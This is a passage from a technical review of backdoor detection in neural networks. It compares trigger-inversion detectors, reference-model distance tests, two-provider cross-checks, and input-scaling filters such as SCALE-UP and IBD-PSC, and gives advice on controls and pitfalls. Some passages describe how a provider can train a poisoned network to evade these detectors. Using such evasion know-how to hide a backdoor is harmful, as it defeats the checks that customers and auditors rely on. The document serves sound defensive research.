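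MM-BD makes no attempt to reconstruct a trigger. Yang and colleagues explain that it starts from the idea that a network overfits to its trigger, whatever form the trigger takes, and becomes unusually confident about the target class. For each class $t$, MM-BD searches for any input $z$ at all that maximises the margin

$$g_t(z)-\max_{k\ne t} g_k(z)$$

where $g_k$ is the network's raw score for class $k$. A class whose largest margin is far above those of the other classes is suspicious. Since the search can start from noise, the tester needs no clean images, but the comparison assumes that clean classes reach broadly similar margins.

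Some clean classes are easy to recognise and have large margins. They can cause false alarms, and they can also hide a real backdoor by making its margin look ordinary. To address this, Yang and colleagues propose class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), which is added to existing detectors. CSO makes the detector's search avoid each class's normal features, so that what the search finds is more likely to come from a trigger.

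Yang and colleagues motivate this with a linear classifier, which scores an input $y$ for class $k$ as $w_k^\top y$. The weights $w_k$ of a clean class are a combination of its training images, while those of the target class also include a contribution from images with the trigger. Suppose the features are ship, horse and trigger. The weights are (3, 0, 0) for ship, a clean class, and (0, 2, 1) for horse, the target class. Among inputs of length 1, the highest possible score is 3 for ship and $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, for horse, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the search for each class cannot use that class's normal feature, the highest scores become 0 for ship and 1 for horse.

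A deep network doesn't separate features so neatly. CSO uses a small clean set, typically ten images per class, to learn which internal features the network relies on for that class. It then adds a penalty to the detector's objective when the search produces similar features. Yang and colleagues trained ten clean networks and ten poisoned ones for each attack and ran each detector on every network with five random seeds. A detection counted only if the detector also named the right target class. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, as percentages of correct verdicts:

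| Detector | Clean networks | BadNets patch | Label-consistent attack | Bpp attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 70 | 100 | 4 | 18 |
| MM-BD | 86 | 82 | 30 | 0 |
| MM-BD with CSO | 96 | 92 | 76 | 36 |

The label-consistent attack leaves all labels correct, and the Bpp attack slightly coarsens the colours of the whole image. CSO clearly helps MM-BD, although each percentage comes from only ten networks tested five times, which is weaker evidence than 50 separate networks would give. Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the attacks subtle by using the lowest poisoning rate that still gave an attack success rate (ASR) of about 90%, which was 0.1% of the training images for the patch.

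They made detection even harder by also putting the trigger on correctly labelled images from other classes, as the TrojAI test teams did. For a patch that made the model classify images of one class as another, this cut Neural Cleanse's detection rate from 94% to 48%. With CSO, MM-BD's detection rate fell from 96% to 70%.

### Keeping the search away from noise

The search for a trigger, known as trigger inversion, can also end in adversarial noise, which fools clean networks as well as poisoned ones and so can't separate them. DISTIL (2025) tries to avoid it by searching through images that a diffusion model can generate. A diffusion model produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step. DISTIL uses 50 steps, and at each one the suspect network pushes the picture in the direction

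$$\nabla_{x}\log\frac{f(y_{tar}\mid x)}{f(y_{src}\mid x)}$$

which makes the target class more likely and the source class less likely. DISTIL also adds a little random noise at every step, because a fragile adversarial pattern should stop working when it is disturbed, while a real trigger should survive.

The finished pattern is a candidate trigger if the network assigns it to the target class with high confidence, for instance 95%. DISTIL then adds the pattern to held-out images of the source class and measures how much the predictions change. The largest change over all pairs of classes is the network's score. Because scoring needs some real images, Mirzaei and colleagues' description of the method as data-free applies only to generating the trigger.

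They report an average accuracy of 88.5% on BackdoorBench, a public collection of poisoned networks, covering eleven attacks on each of three datasets. BackdoorBench had only one clean network per architecture, so they added 100 others. The average on six TrojAI rounds was 81.4%. An ablation on the latest of these rounds supports the main idea. A version that had clean images for the search scored 83.9% with the diffusion model and 57.4% when it optimised pixels directly.

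Searching every pair of classes is slow, so DISTIL has a fast version that tries only the least similar source class for each target. In Mirzaei and colleagues' own tests, the fast version scored between 2 and 6 percentage points lower on every TrojAI round, although they say it maintains DISTIL's detection power. They also tuned DISTIL's settings on TrojAI training networks. With fixed settings, accuracy on the latest round fell from 80.4% to 73.3%, and the lower figure is probably a better guide for someone testing an unfamiliar pool of networks.

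### Why fruit leaves no small trigger

The size argument behind Neural Cleanse and K-Arm doesn't hold for the backdoors in the Szeged pools. If a 3 × 3 patch makes a network classify any picture as a horse, the smallest sufficient mask covers at most 9 pixels. There is no such bound for a network that has learned to classify fruit as a horse. Replacing a dog picture with a picture of fruit would work, but that changes all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. Pasting a small piece of fruit beside the dog might also work, or the network might still classify the picture as a dog. Nothing in its training forces it to ignore the dog, whereas patch training puts the same patch on pictures of many things and gives them all one label, which forces the network to ignore what else is in the picture.

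The fruit pictures also have no fixed pattern in common, since images like a banana and a bunch of grapes share few pixels, so there may be no single mask and pattern that reproduces what the network learned from them. Every clean class has natural triggers, such as antlers or a horse's head. If the smallest trigger for the poisoned class is about as large as these, it won't be an outlier.

This explanation is plausible, but no one has shown that it is why the detectors failed. Berta and colleagues say only that K-Arm "probably" fails because semantic backdoors lack small triggers. There is also reason to expect some success, because the poisoned class often attracts unfamiliar pictures in general, so any odd-looking patch might push an image into it more easily than into other classes. Comparing the mask sizes of triggers recovered for attacked and unattacked classes would help settle this,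 and K-Arm's search already produces such triggers.

In theory, MM-BD with CSO looks better suited to the problem. It needs no shared patch and searches for inputs that the network confidently calls a horse even though they lack normal horse features. Images of fruit fit that description fairly well in a poisoned network. Berta and colleagues use a similar idea to generate test images for their own method, and some of these images resemble fruit. But they didn't run MM-BD, and none of the thirteen attacks that Yang and colleagues list is a semantic backdoor of this kind.

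### How the Szeged team ran them

Berta and colleagues ran K-Arm with its default settings, including 1,000 optimisation steps, on every pair of classes. A pool of 28 networks with ten classes each has 2,520 such pairs. Because K-Arm examined all of them, the attacked class was always among the candidates, and a miss cannot be explained by its having been skipped. But for each pair, K-Arm looks for a change that turns images of one known class into another, and the fruit belongs to neither class.

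For Ex-Ray, they used the published code, changed the input transformations to suit their networks, and kept the recommended threshold of 0.8. They supplied 20 example images per class, once from the training set and once from the test set, and scored the two versions separately. They don't name the detector that supplied Ex-Ray with triggers, although the choice can affect its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 networks with reflection backdoors, Liu and colleagues found that Ex-Ray was 85% accurate with triggers from ABS and 68% with triggers from Neural Cleanse.

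DFTND also ran with its default settings and classified every CIFAR-10 network as clean. The highest score was 14.22, far below the default cutoff of 100. This result doesn't show whether the poisoned networks scored higher than the clean ones, because the default cutoff would miss any difference among scores this low.

### Checks before a result counts

Someone repeating these runs should first pass clean images through the detector's own loading code and confirm that the network's accuracy matches the known figure. A mismatch usually points to a problem with input normalisation. Many networks expect each colour channel to have its mean subtracted and then be divided by its standard deviation. If the mean is 0.49 and the standard deviation is 0.25, black (0) becomes −1.96 and white (1) becomes 2.04. A detector that applies its pattern after this step but limits the pattern to values between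 0 and 1 can produce only shades between 0.49 and 0.74 on the original scale, so it cannot rebuild a white square.

The mask needs a similar check. In Neural Cleanse its values run from 0 to 1, and all colour channels share one mask. An implementation that counts each channel separately triples every mask size. The anomaly index wouldn't change, because the MAD triples too, but comparisons with a fixed size threshold would be wrong. A fixed threshold also depends on image size. Liu and colleagues let ABS find triggers of up to 900 pixels on the second TrojAI round. That is 88% of a CIFAR-10 image, so the same limit would rule out almost nothing there.

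The tester should also confirm that each search succeeded before comparing masks. If a trigger never gets the images into its class, the size penalty can shrink the mask to almost nothing, and the outlier test will flag the class because the optimisation failed. A search can also succeed with a bogus trigger if it has too few clean images. In the fourth TrojAI round, detectors had only two to five per class, and Liu and colleagues found that this made it very easy to find bogus triggers that worked on all of them. Testing each trigger on images that the search hasn't used would expose the bogus ones.

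The number of searches determines much of the running time, and it grows at different rates:

| Method | Searches for 10 classes | Searches for 100 classes | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 10 | 100 | yes |
| K-Arm, all pairs | 90 | 9,900 | yes |
| MM-BD | 10 | 100 | none |
| MM-BD with CSO | 10 | 100 | about 10 per class |
| DISTIL | 90 | 9,900 | for scoring |
| DISTIL, fast version | 10 | 100 | for scoring |

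Ex-Ray adds about 12 seconds for each trigger it checks. On TrojAI networks, this averaged 95 seconds per network, after ABS had spent 337 seconds finding the triggers. Recording the time for every network helps spot faulty runs, since a run that finishes far too quickly may have skipped classes or stopped before the masks converged.

### Why every detector needs a positive control

A detector can pass all these checks and still not work, for example because a library has changed or a default was meant for another architecture. The direct test is a positive control, in which the tester runs the detector on models it was designed for, such as networks with a patch backdoor, and confirms that it flags them. Berta and colleagues report no such run for K-Arm, Ex-Ray or DFTND, so when DFTND classifies every network as clean, a reader can't tell whether the method can't detect semantic backdoors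 or was installed incorrectly.

The same doubt applies to K-Arm's J of 0 on several pools, since flagging every network and flagging none would both give that score. On the standard CIFAR-10 pool, 19 of K-Arm's 28 verdicts were correct. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so this is a weak sign that K-Arm was working there.

A good control has two stages. To test the installation, the tester first runs the detector on networks released by its authors, with their settings, and checks that it reproduces the published results. The tester then plants an ordinary patch in networks with the same architecture, dataset and training as the pool, confirms that the ASR is high, and runs the adapted detector on them. If the detector finds the patches but not the fruit, the type of backdoor is the likely reason. If it passes the first stage but misses the patches in the second,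 the problem is the adaptation or the new setting, and the result for fruit is weak evidence about semantic backdoors.

Each way of training needs its own second stage. Berta and colleagues used adversarially trained networks in four of their six main pools. Such networks are designed to resist small changes to their inputs, so a detector that searches for small changes might fail on them even when the backdoor is a patch. Without networks that have patch backdoors and were trained in the same way, a tester can't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the semantic backdoor.

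The control can be small. If a working detector finds 90% of patch backdoors, it will find at least three out of five about 99% of the time, so a score of zero or one would be strong evidence of a fault. For the Szeged pools, five patched networks for each way of training would add 30 networks to the existing 168. The tester can also compare the recovered triggers with the true trigger size. For a 3 × 3 patch, Neural Cleanse should recover a mask with a size of about 9 or less.

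The control must also include clean networks, which the pool already contains. Yang and colleagues found that BTI-DBF, another inversion detector, flagged every network they gave it as backdoored, because it always outputs the most likely target class and has no rule for deciding that there isn't one. It would have looked perfect if tested only on patched networks.

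## Using ModelDiff to measure distance from clean reference models

Neural Cleanse and its successors search a suspect network for a trigger. A tester who has clean networks trained for the same task can instead measure how differently the suspect behaves from them, without guessing what the trigger looks like. ModelDiff is one way to measure this, although Li and colleagues designed it to find copied networks.

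### Pairs of normal and adversarial images

A copied network may do a different job from the original. A company might take a network that recognises everyday objects and fine-tune it to tell 102 kinds of flower apart. Its 102 outputs have no counterparts in the original, so Li and colleagues compare how far each network's output moves when an image changes.

Ordinary images give little evidence of whether one model was copied from another, because any two competent animal classifiers give similar outputs for two cats and different outputs for a cat and a dog. ModelDiff therefore pairs each normal image $x_i$ with an adversarial version $x_i'$, which has small changes that push the network's output far from its output for $x_i$. A network's response to $x_i'$ depends on the exact position of its decision boundaries, the borders between the inputs it assigns to different classes, and a copy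 largely inherits these boundaries from the original.

ModelDiff chooses the adversarial images $X'$ to maximise

$$\text{score}(X') = \operatorname*{mean}_i \|f(x_i')-f(x_i)\|_2 + \lambda \operatorname*{mean}_{i,j} \|f(x_i')-f(x_j')\|_2$$

where $f$ is one of the two networks. The first term rewards images that move the output a long way. The second rewards variety, so that the images don't all end up in one class. If the tester has the weights of $f$, gradient ascent finds the images. Otherwise, ModelDiff changes randomly chosen pixels a little and keeps the changes that raise the score. This slower search reached 70% to 80% correctness after one to three hours and then got worse, because the images began to fool unrelated networks too.

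### The decision distance vector

For each pair, ModelDiff records the cosine distance between the network's two outputs:

$$v_i = 1-\frac{\langle f(x_i),\,f(x_i')\rangle}{\|f(x_i)\|\,\|f(x_i')\|}$$

The list of these distances, $DDV_f = (v_1,\dots,v_n)$, is the network's decision distance vector (DDV). The similarity of two networks $f$ and $g$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors for the same pairs:

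$$\text{sim}(f,g) = \frac{\langle DDV_f,\,DDV_g\rangle}{\|DDV_f\|\,\|DDV_g\|}$$

Suppose a network with two classes outputs (0.9, 0.1) for a normal image and (0.1, 0.9) for its adversarial version. The cosine distance between these outputs is 1 − 0.18/0.82, or about 0.78. With two more image pairs, the network's vector of distances might be (0.78, 0.10, 0.60). A second clean network has the vector (0.70, 0.20, 0.50), and a suspect has (0.10, 0.80, 0.50). The first clean network's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the second's and 0.49 with the suspect's. Subtracting from 1 gives distances of 0.01 and 0.51.

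The vector doesn't record which class an adversarial image moved to, so two networks can have the same vector even if one classifies the image as a truck and the other as a frog. The similarity score also doesn't reflect how much the outputs change overall. The vectors (0.2, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) have a similarity of 1, although the second network's outputs change twice as much for every pair.

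### From finding copies to finding backdoors

Li and colleagues tested ModelDiff on 114 networks. They took two networks trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them to recognise flowers or dog breeds, and made further copies by compression, imitation and theft. For theft, they trained a network with a different architecture on the old one's outputs. ModelDiff scored 91.7%. It ranked all 132 related pairs that didn't involve theft above 71 comparison pairs that contained an unrelated network, but did not do so for any of the 12 theft pairs.

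Pairing normal images with adversarial ones helped ModelDiff. With only one type, correctness on the 84 direct copies fell to between 61% and 86% of its usual level. Photographs from an unrelated dataset worked as well as relevant ones, but random noise did not.

Li and colleagues explain that stealing a network is almost the same as retraining one. This is a problem for someone using ModelDiff to look for backdoors, because their clean reference networks are all trained from scratch. To decide whether a network is a copy, Li and colleagues recommend comparing its similarity score with the highest score among independently trained networks, which can include networks trained on the same data. They treat these networks as unrelated, but backdoor detection requires the clean ones to look alike so that a backdoored one stands out.

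Berta and colleagues rejected another copy detector, IPGuard, because it compares labels near the decision boundaries, which move a lot when only the starting weights change. ModelDiff also depends on these boundaries, so it was far from guaranteed to work. On the six main pools, its J ranged from 0.29 to 1.

To use it as a detector, Berta and colleagues measure the distance $d$ from the suspect $\theta$ to every clean reference model and take the median:

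$$s(\theta)=\operatorname{med}\{d(\theta,\theta_i) : \theta_i \in M\setminus\{\theta\}\}$$

The score $s(\theta)$ is the median distance from a model $\theta$ to the clean models in $M$. Clean models are scored the same way, so when $\theta$ is in $M$, it is left out of its own comparison. If $s(\theta)$ exceeds a threshold, the authority calls the suspect poisoned. The median keeps one unusual reference model from deciding the result. For example, distances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30 have a median of 0.03 but a mean of 0.084.

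The poisoned reference models help set the threshold but aren't used to compute the score. This makes sense when the provider's backdoor is unknown, because a model that classifies fruit as horses won't necessarily resemble one that classifies furniture as ships.

Scoring a full pool of 28 models takes 378 comparisons, or a little under two hours at the 18 seconds per pair that Li and colleagues report. The adversarial images in each comparison come from one of the two models, and swapping the models can change the result. A tester should therefore always generate the images from the same side of the comparison, such as the model under test, both when setting the threshold and when judging a suspect.

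Testers can also run a simple positive control by fine-tuning one clean network slightly and checking that ModelDiff rates the result as closer to the original than to the other clean networks. A failure probably means the installation is faulty, but a pass doesn't show that ModelDiff can detect a backdoor, because recognising a fine-tuned copy is much easier.

A tester should also check that they are installing the right program. *ModelDiff: A Framework for Comparing Learning Algorithms* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes an unrelated method with the same name and its own public code. That method compares two ways of training, such as with and without random cropping of the images. It trains many networks on random subsets of the data to estimate how much each prediction depends on each training example. It then outputs groups of images that the two ways of training handle differently,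 but it does not give the distance between two individual networks that the formula above requires.

### Comparing outputs directly

All the networks in a Szeged pool have the same classes in the same order, so a tester can compare their outputs directly. Berta and colleagues keep the median and the threshold but replace ModelDiff with simpler distances. To compare two networks, they run both on the same set of images, called the distance test set, measure how far apart the outputs are on each image, and combine these distances into one number.

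They tried five ways of comparing the outputs on an image. The simplest checks whether the predicted labels differ. Three others compare the predicted probabilities, using cross-entropy, Kullback-Leibler divergence or cosine distance. The most reliable was the cosine distance between logits (CosL), the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities:

$$\text{CosL}(x) = 1-\frac{\langle z_1(x),\,z_2(x)\rangle}{\|z_1(x)\|\,\|z_2(x)\|}$$

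Logits preserve differences that nearly disappear in probabilities. Suppose one network gives a dog picture the logits (8, 2, 0) for dog, horse and ship, and another gives it (8, 0, 2). Both predict a dog with more than 99% confidence. The cosine distance between their probabilities is less than 0.00001, but the distance between their logits, CosL, is about 0.06. If a backdoor slightly changes how a network ranks horses on ordinary pictures, comparing logits is a good way to look for that change.

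The tester can choose from five distance test sets:

| Set | Images | New for each suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Training | the task's training images | no |
| Test | other images from the same task | no |
| Adversarial | test images altered to fool the network | yes |
| Inverted | images generated from the network itself | yes |
| Random | uniform noise | no |

Berta and colleagues build the adversarial set with ten PGD steps of 0.01 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. They set no separate limit on the total change, so a colour value can move by up to 0.1, about three times the limit in their stronger adversarial training.

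The training images were less useful than the test images. This may be because all the networks have learned to fit the training images, so their outputs on those images differ less.

To combine the distances over a set, they tried the average, median, maximum and standard deviation. Suppose four images give distances of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45 for one suspect, and 0.15 each for another. Both average 0.15, but the standard deviation is 0.17 for the first and 0 for the second, so it picks out a network that behaves oddly on only some inputs. The median would not reflect the odd image, and the maximum would depend on it entirely. The standard deviation worked best overall, but it would be low for a suspect that differed from the clean networks by the same large amount on every image.

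Berta and colleagues tried all 100 combinations of these options on four pools and chose CosL with the standard deviation. They then compared this setting with ModelDiff on six pools, including those four. They ran ModelDiff with its default settings, so part of their method's advantage may come from tuning.

### Generating images that expose a backdoor

None of the ordinary images contains the backdoor, so the inverted set tries to recreate it. Berta and colleagues do this in two steps. They start with a training image of class $y$, such as a horse, and record its features $h$, which are the activations just before the logits. They then search for different features that the network would still call a horse:

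$$h^*=\arg\min_{\hat h}\big[\gamma\cos(h,\hat h)-p_y(\hat h)\big]$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of class $y$, and $\cos$ is cosine similarity. The weight $\gamma$ is 0.1, so the search weights a confident prediction more heavily than moving away from the original horse.

The second step looks for an actual image with those features. Changing pixels directly could easily produce meaningless noise, so a small generator network $g$ with adjustable weights $\theta_g$ draws the picture:

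$$\theta_g^*=\arg\max_{\theta_g}\big[\gamma\cos(h(g(\theta_g)),\,h^*)+p_y(g(\theta_g))\big]$$

Berta and colleagues repeat this until they have ten images per class, discarding any image that the network assigns to the intended class with less than 50% confidence. In a clean network, the images are unusual versions of the class or odd shapes that happen to activate it. A poisoned network can also produce images that resemble what it was trained to misclassify. In their example, a network trained to classify fruit and vegetables as horses produced fruit-like images for the horse class. Clean reference networks are unlikely to classify such images as horses, so their outputs are far from those of the poisoned network.

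The inverted set is most useful against a provider who knows the test. Berta and colleagues simulated one who starts from a clean network $\theta^*$ and trains the poisoned one with the loss

$$\alpha\,\text{CrossEntropy} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{CosL}(z(x,\theta^*),\,z(x,\theta))$$

The second term applies only to the clean training images. It keeps the poisoned network's logits close to those of a clean network on ordinary pictures, which are the inputs used to compare networks on the training and test sets. It doesn't constrain the network on fruit, and the inverted set is meant to include such inputs. A smaller $\alpha$ hides the backdoor better but makes it harder to activate. On these disguised networks, the full two-step method did better than three simplified versions for almost every value of $\alpha$.

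Comparing a suspect network with clean ones should produce fewer false alarms from natural shortcuts in the data than examining the suspect alone. If every clean network classifies a bus as a truck, an inverted image that looks like a bus won't increase the distance much, because the references classify it the same way as the suspect. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a backdoor close to such a shortcut, a case that Berta and colleagues partly excluded from their pools.

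### Why two clean networks differ

The clean networks in a pool differ only in their random seeds, but even tiny differences can grow during training. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) cites experiments in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a very different network.

Similar accuracy can hide these differences. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) cites seeds that differ by 1.3% in test accuracy under standard CIFAR-10 training. It finds that this gap is largely luck, because seeds that do well on one set of test images do no better than average on another. But equally good networks can still make different mistakes. Two networks with 94% accuracy, the average in the standard CIFAR-10 pool, could disagree on up to 12% of the test images.

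The differences can be larger on unfamiliar images, which matter most for a semantic backdoor. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes networks that all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training data. In two of the setups, the five seeds split into clearly separate groups, with most doing well on three kinds of unfamiliar images and one or two doing much worse on all three. If the mystery shopper's task had a split like this, a pool of 14 clean networks might contain only one or two of the rarer kind, or none, and another clean network of that kind could then look poisoned.

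### What the references must have in common with the suspect

ModelDiff can compare networks with different architectures and tasks, as long as they accept inputs of the same shape. Li and colleagues tested it only on convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet. The backdoor test has much stricter requirements, because any difference between the suspect model and the references can add to the suspect's distance. It works only because the tester knows the data, training recipe and architecture and has trusted clean models.

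The training data must be clean too. If someone has hidden mislabelled fruit in the training set that the authority supplies, the "clean" reference models will learn the same backdoor, and a suspect model with it will look normal.

DFBScanner, the detector in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), also needs reference models, although it doesn't compare outputs on images. It calculates a score for each class from a network's final layer and compares these scores with an average over clean networks. Its threshold comes from sets of clean and backdoored models and depends on the architecture and dataset.

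Training for too few epochs or not following the instructions carefully can also cause a false alarm. A network trained for half the agreed time has different decision boundaries and probably makes different mistakes, so it can be far from the references without having a backdoor. CosL removes one effect of short training because it ignores the overall size of the logits. For example, the distance between the logits (4, 1, 0) and (8, 2, 0) is zero. But changes in the logits' relative sizes still affect the distance.

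Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured this kind of error for a different detector, which compares a fine-tuned language model's weights with those of a few clean fine-tuned models. In one test it flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and their scores were 5% and 6% above the threshold. The method's earlier false positive rate came from models that all used one recipe, so it didn't cover this case. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in the test. The rescaling doesn't apply directly to distances between outputs, but the Szeged authority could run a similar test by training a few clean networks with half the epochs or the wrong learning rate and counting how many its threshold flags.

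Berta and colleagues argue that such alarms aren't necessarily a flaw, because a customer who gets less training than agreed has also lost out. That is reasonable for quality control, but a large distance isn't enough to accuse a provider of planting a backdoor. It shows only that the delivered model differs from what the recipe normally produces. The authority would need more evidence, such as inverted images showing that the model assigns one class to inputs that don't belong in it.

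### Cross-examining two providers

*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for clean reference models. A customer gives two independent providers the same task, clean data and settings, then compares the networks they return. The customer can't see what either provider does with the data and settings.

Lie Detector searches for a trigger with a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does. It also looks for a trigger that makes the two networks represent the same images differently, which it measures by centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a set of images, each network produces a table $K$ that records how similarly it represents every pair of images. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

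$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_1K_2)}{\|K_1\|_F\,\|K_2\|_F}$$

Like ModelDiff, CKA compares relationships within each network, so the two networks can have different architectures. In the deepest ResNet-18 layer that Wang, Liang and colleagues examined, CKA was 0.872 for clean models and 0.427 for backdoored ones. In the first layer, the values were 0.974 and 0.945. The printed search objective minimises $1-\text{CKA}$, which would make the representations more alike, although the stated aim is to make them differ, so anyone who reimplements the search should check the signs.

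A trigger found this way may still be ordinary adversarial noise. The customer therefore fine-tunes both networks on 10% of the clean data and tests the trigger again. Fine-tuning tends to weaken a planted backdoor, so Lie Detector flags a network if the trigger's success rate drops by more than 20 percentage points. In an ablation covering six architectures, the trigger search alone wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of clean networks. Adding the fine-tuning check reduced the false positive rate to zero without missing any more backdoors.

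On CIFAR-10, Lie Detector made no mistakes against three attacks, each tested on 20 clean and 20 backdoored ResNet-18 networks. It is also far cheaper to set up than the Szeged pool because the customer pays for two training runs instead of 28. But with only one other network for comparison, the customer can't measure how much clean networks normally differ. If both providers planted the same backdoor, the difference that Lie Detector relies on could disappear.

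It also shares Neural Cleanse's difficulty with backdoors triggered by natural pictures, such as fruit. The search penalises large masks and patterns, and the five attacks that Wang, Liang and colleagues list for ordinary image classifiers all alter the picture rather than use a natural one as the trigger. A customer could keep the two providers but replace the trigger search with inverted images, generated from each network and shown to the other. If one network classified fruit-like images as horses and the other didn't, that would be a good reason to investigate. Neither team tested this combination, and without a pool of clean reference models the customer wouldn't know how often two clean networks disagree as strongly.

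## Turning SCALE-UP from an input filter into a test of whole models

To compare SCALE-UP with ModelDiff and the trigger searches, a tester has to combine SCALE-UP's scores for many images into one score for the network. Whether that can work depends on what the image scores measure.

### Counting how often the label survives

Guo and colleagues started from an earlier finding that brightening a trigger doesn't weaken an attack and can even strengthen it. A defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so SCALE-UP brightens the whole image. It multiplies every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by each factor in a set $S$, cuts anything above 1 back to 1, and asks the network for a label each time. The scaled prediction consistency (SPC) of an image $x$ is the share of these labels that match the original one:

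$$SPC(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbb{1}\{C(n\cdot x)=C(x)\}$$

Here $C(x)$ is the network's label for $x$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. Guo and colleagues give {3, 5, 7, 9, 11} as an example set of factors. Suppose a network calls a picture a horse, still calls it a horse at factors 3 and 5, and calls it a bird at 7, 9 and 11. The picture's SPC is 2/5, or 0.4. A second picture that stays a horse at all five factors scores 1. With a threshold of 0.7, SCALE-UP would flag only the second picture. Five factors allow only six possible scores, so many images tie.

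The evidence for the idea comes from comparing clean and poisoned networks on CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues used the BadNets patch and ISSBA, an attack that hides a different faint pattern in each image. In the poisoned networks, confidence in the original label stayed fairly steady for triggered images as the factor rose, but fell for clean images. In a clean network, it fell for both kinds of image.

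Guo and colleagues also prove a theorem by treating the network as a much simpler classifier that labels an image by its similarity to the training images. Under that assumption, a brightened image with a trigger keeps the attacker's label as the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones. Their own attacks poisoned only 5% to 10% of the training images, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. They acknowledge that SCALE-UP needs a network that has overfitted to its trigger, and expect it to do much worse when the attack success rate (ASR) is low. They also found that it can fail on simple tasks such as classifying handwritten digits and traffic signs, perhaps because the network overfits to the clean images too.

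### Adjusting for each class

Some classes are naturally more stable than others under brightening, which causes false alarms. If the tester has a few clean images of each class, SCALE-UP can measure the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the SPC for each class and use them to adjust a new image's score according to its predicted label.

The printed formula for this step is $SPC(x)-\mu/\sigma$, not the usual $(SPC(x)-\mu)/\sigma$, so anyone reimplementing it should check the published code. The two formulas can rank images differently. For example, suppose two images each have an SPC of 0.6, but the first one's class has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while the second one's class has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The usual formula gives 2 for the first image, which is suspicious, and −0.5 for the second, which is ordinary. The printed formula gives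 −3.4 and −1.4, so it ranks the second image as more suspicious. Guo and colleagues add that they automatically balance the two terms, but the formula doesn't show how.

The adjustment made little difference in their tests. With 100 clean images per class, the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.928 to 0.933.

### The original results

These averages cover six attacks. For each, Guo and colleagues trained a network with an ASR of at least 97% and scored triggered test images against clean ones. They added a slightly noisy copy of every image to both groups, so that a detector couldn't succeed by fitting the exact test images. On Tiny ImageNet, the average AUROC without clean images was 0.905. The best competing method, DeepSweep, averaged about 0.80 on both datasets. SCALE-UP's lowest score was 0.763, against an attack whose trigger is a faint pattern optimised to fool networks. Checking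 an image took about 5% longer than classifying it, because the network can process all the brightened copies in one batch.

An attacker who controls the training can evade SCALE-UP. Guo and colleagues trained a network to give brightened triggered images their correct labels, and SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467, slightly worse than chance. This training also made the backdoor so fragile that mild random noise disabled it. An input filter could therefore add noise to incoming images, but that doesn't help someone who has no triggered images and wants to know whether the model has a backdoor.

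All the AUROC figures measure how well two kinds of image are separated in the same poisoned network, but a model-level test has to tell a poisoned network from a clean one.

### What happens when pixels reach the limit

In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe a weakness in the brightening step. A black pixel stays black whatever the factor, and a white pixel is already at the limit, so a clean image made mostly of black and white areas hardly changes, keeps its label, and looks suspicious. SCALE-UP can also miss a poisoned image with a bright trigger, because brightening can turn the trigger's surroundings white too, making the trigger disappear.

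Multiplying by 3 raises any colour value above 0.33 to the limit of 1, and multiplying by 11 does the same to any value above 0.09. A brown pixel with red, green and blue values of (0.5, 0.2, 0.05) becomes orange (1, 0.6, 0.15) at factor 3 and pale yellow (1, 1, 0.55) at factor 11. At the higher factors, an ordinary photograph loses most of its shading, and a white square is no longer visible against a light sky.

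Hou and colleagues measured SCALE-UP's false alarms on CIFAR-10 for eight attacks. It flagged 19% to 29% of clean images from classes that were not under attack, and 54% to 94% of clean images from the target class. An input filter with these error rates would block a large share of clean inputs. The gap between the classes could be useful for a model-level test, because it suggests that poisoning makes a whole class more stable. But the comparison doesn't include the same classes in clean networks, so part of the gap may not come from poisoning.

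### Scaling the weights instead

Weights have no upper limit, so Hou and colleagues scale them instead of the pixels. Their method, also called IBD-PSC, works on the batch normalisation layers, which put a network's internal activations $a$ on a common scale and then stretch and shift them:

$$b=\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ during training. IBD-PSC multiplies both by 1.5, starting with the last such layer and moving towards the input one layer at a time. It stops when the altered network gets more than 60% of a small set of clean images wrong. If that takes $k$ layers, IBD-PSC makes five altered networks, with $k$ to $k+4$ scaled layers, and averages their confidence in the label $y'$ that the original network gave the image:

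$$PSC(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=k}^{k+4}\hat F_i(x)_{y'}$$

An image with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95 has an average of 0.97, which exceeds the threshold of 0.9. A clean image might have confidences of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.38.

Hou and colleagues explain in theory why this should work. In their model of a poisoned network, the target class covers a wider spread of features than any other class, so features that scaling pushes far enough from the centre end up in the target class. Clean images from other classes therefore change label, while triggered images keep the target label they already had. The theory also implies that clean images of the target class should keep their label and cause false alarms, but this doesn't fully match the results. IBD-PSC wrongly flagged 69% of these images for WaNet, the attack that warps the image, but only 0.2% for the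 BadNets patch.

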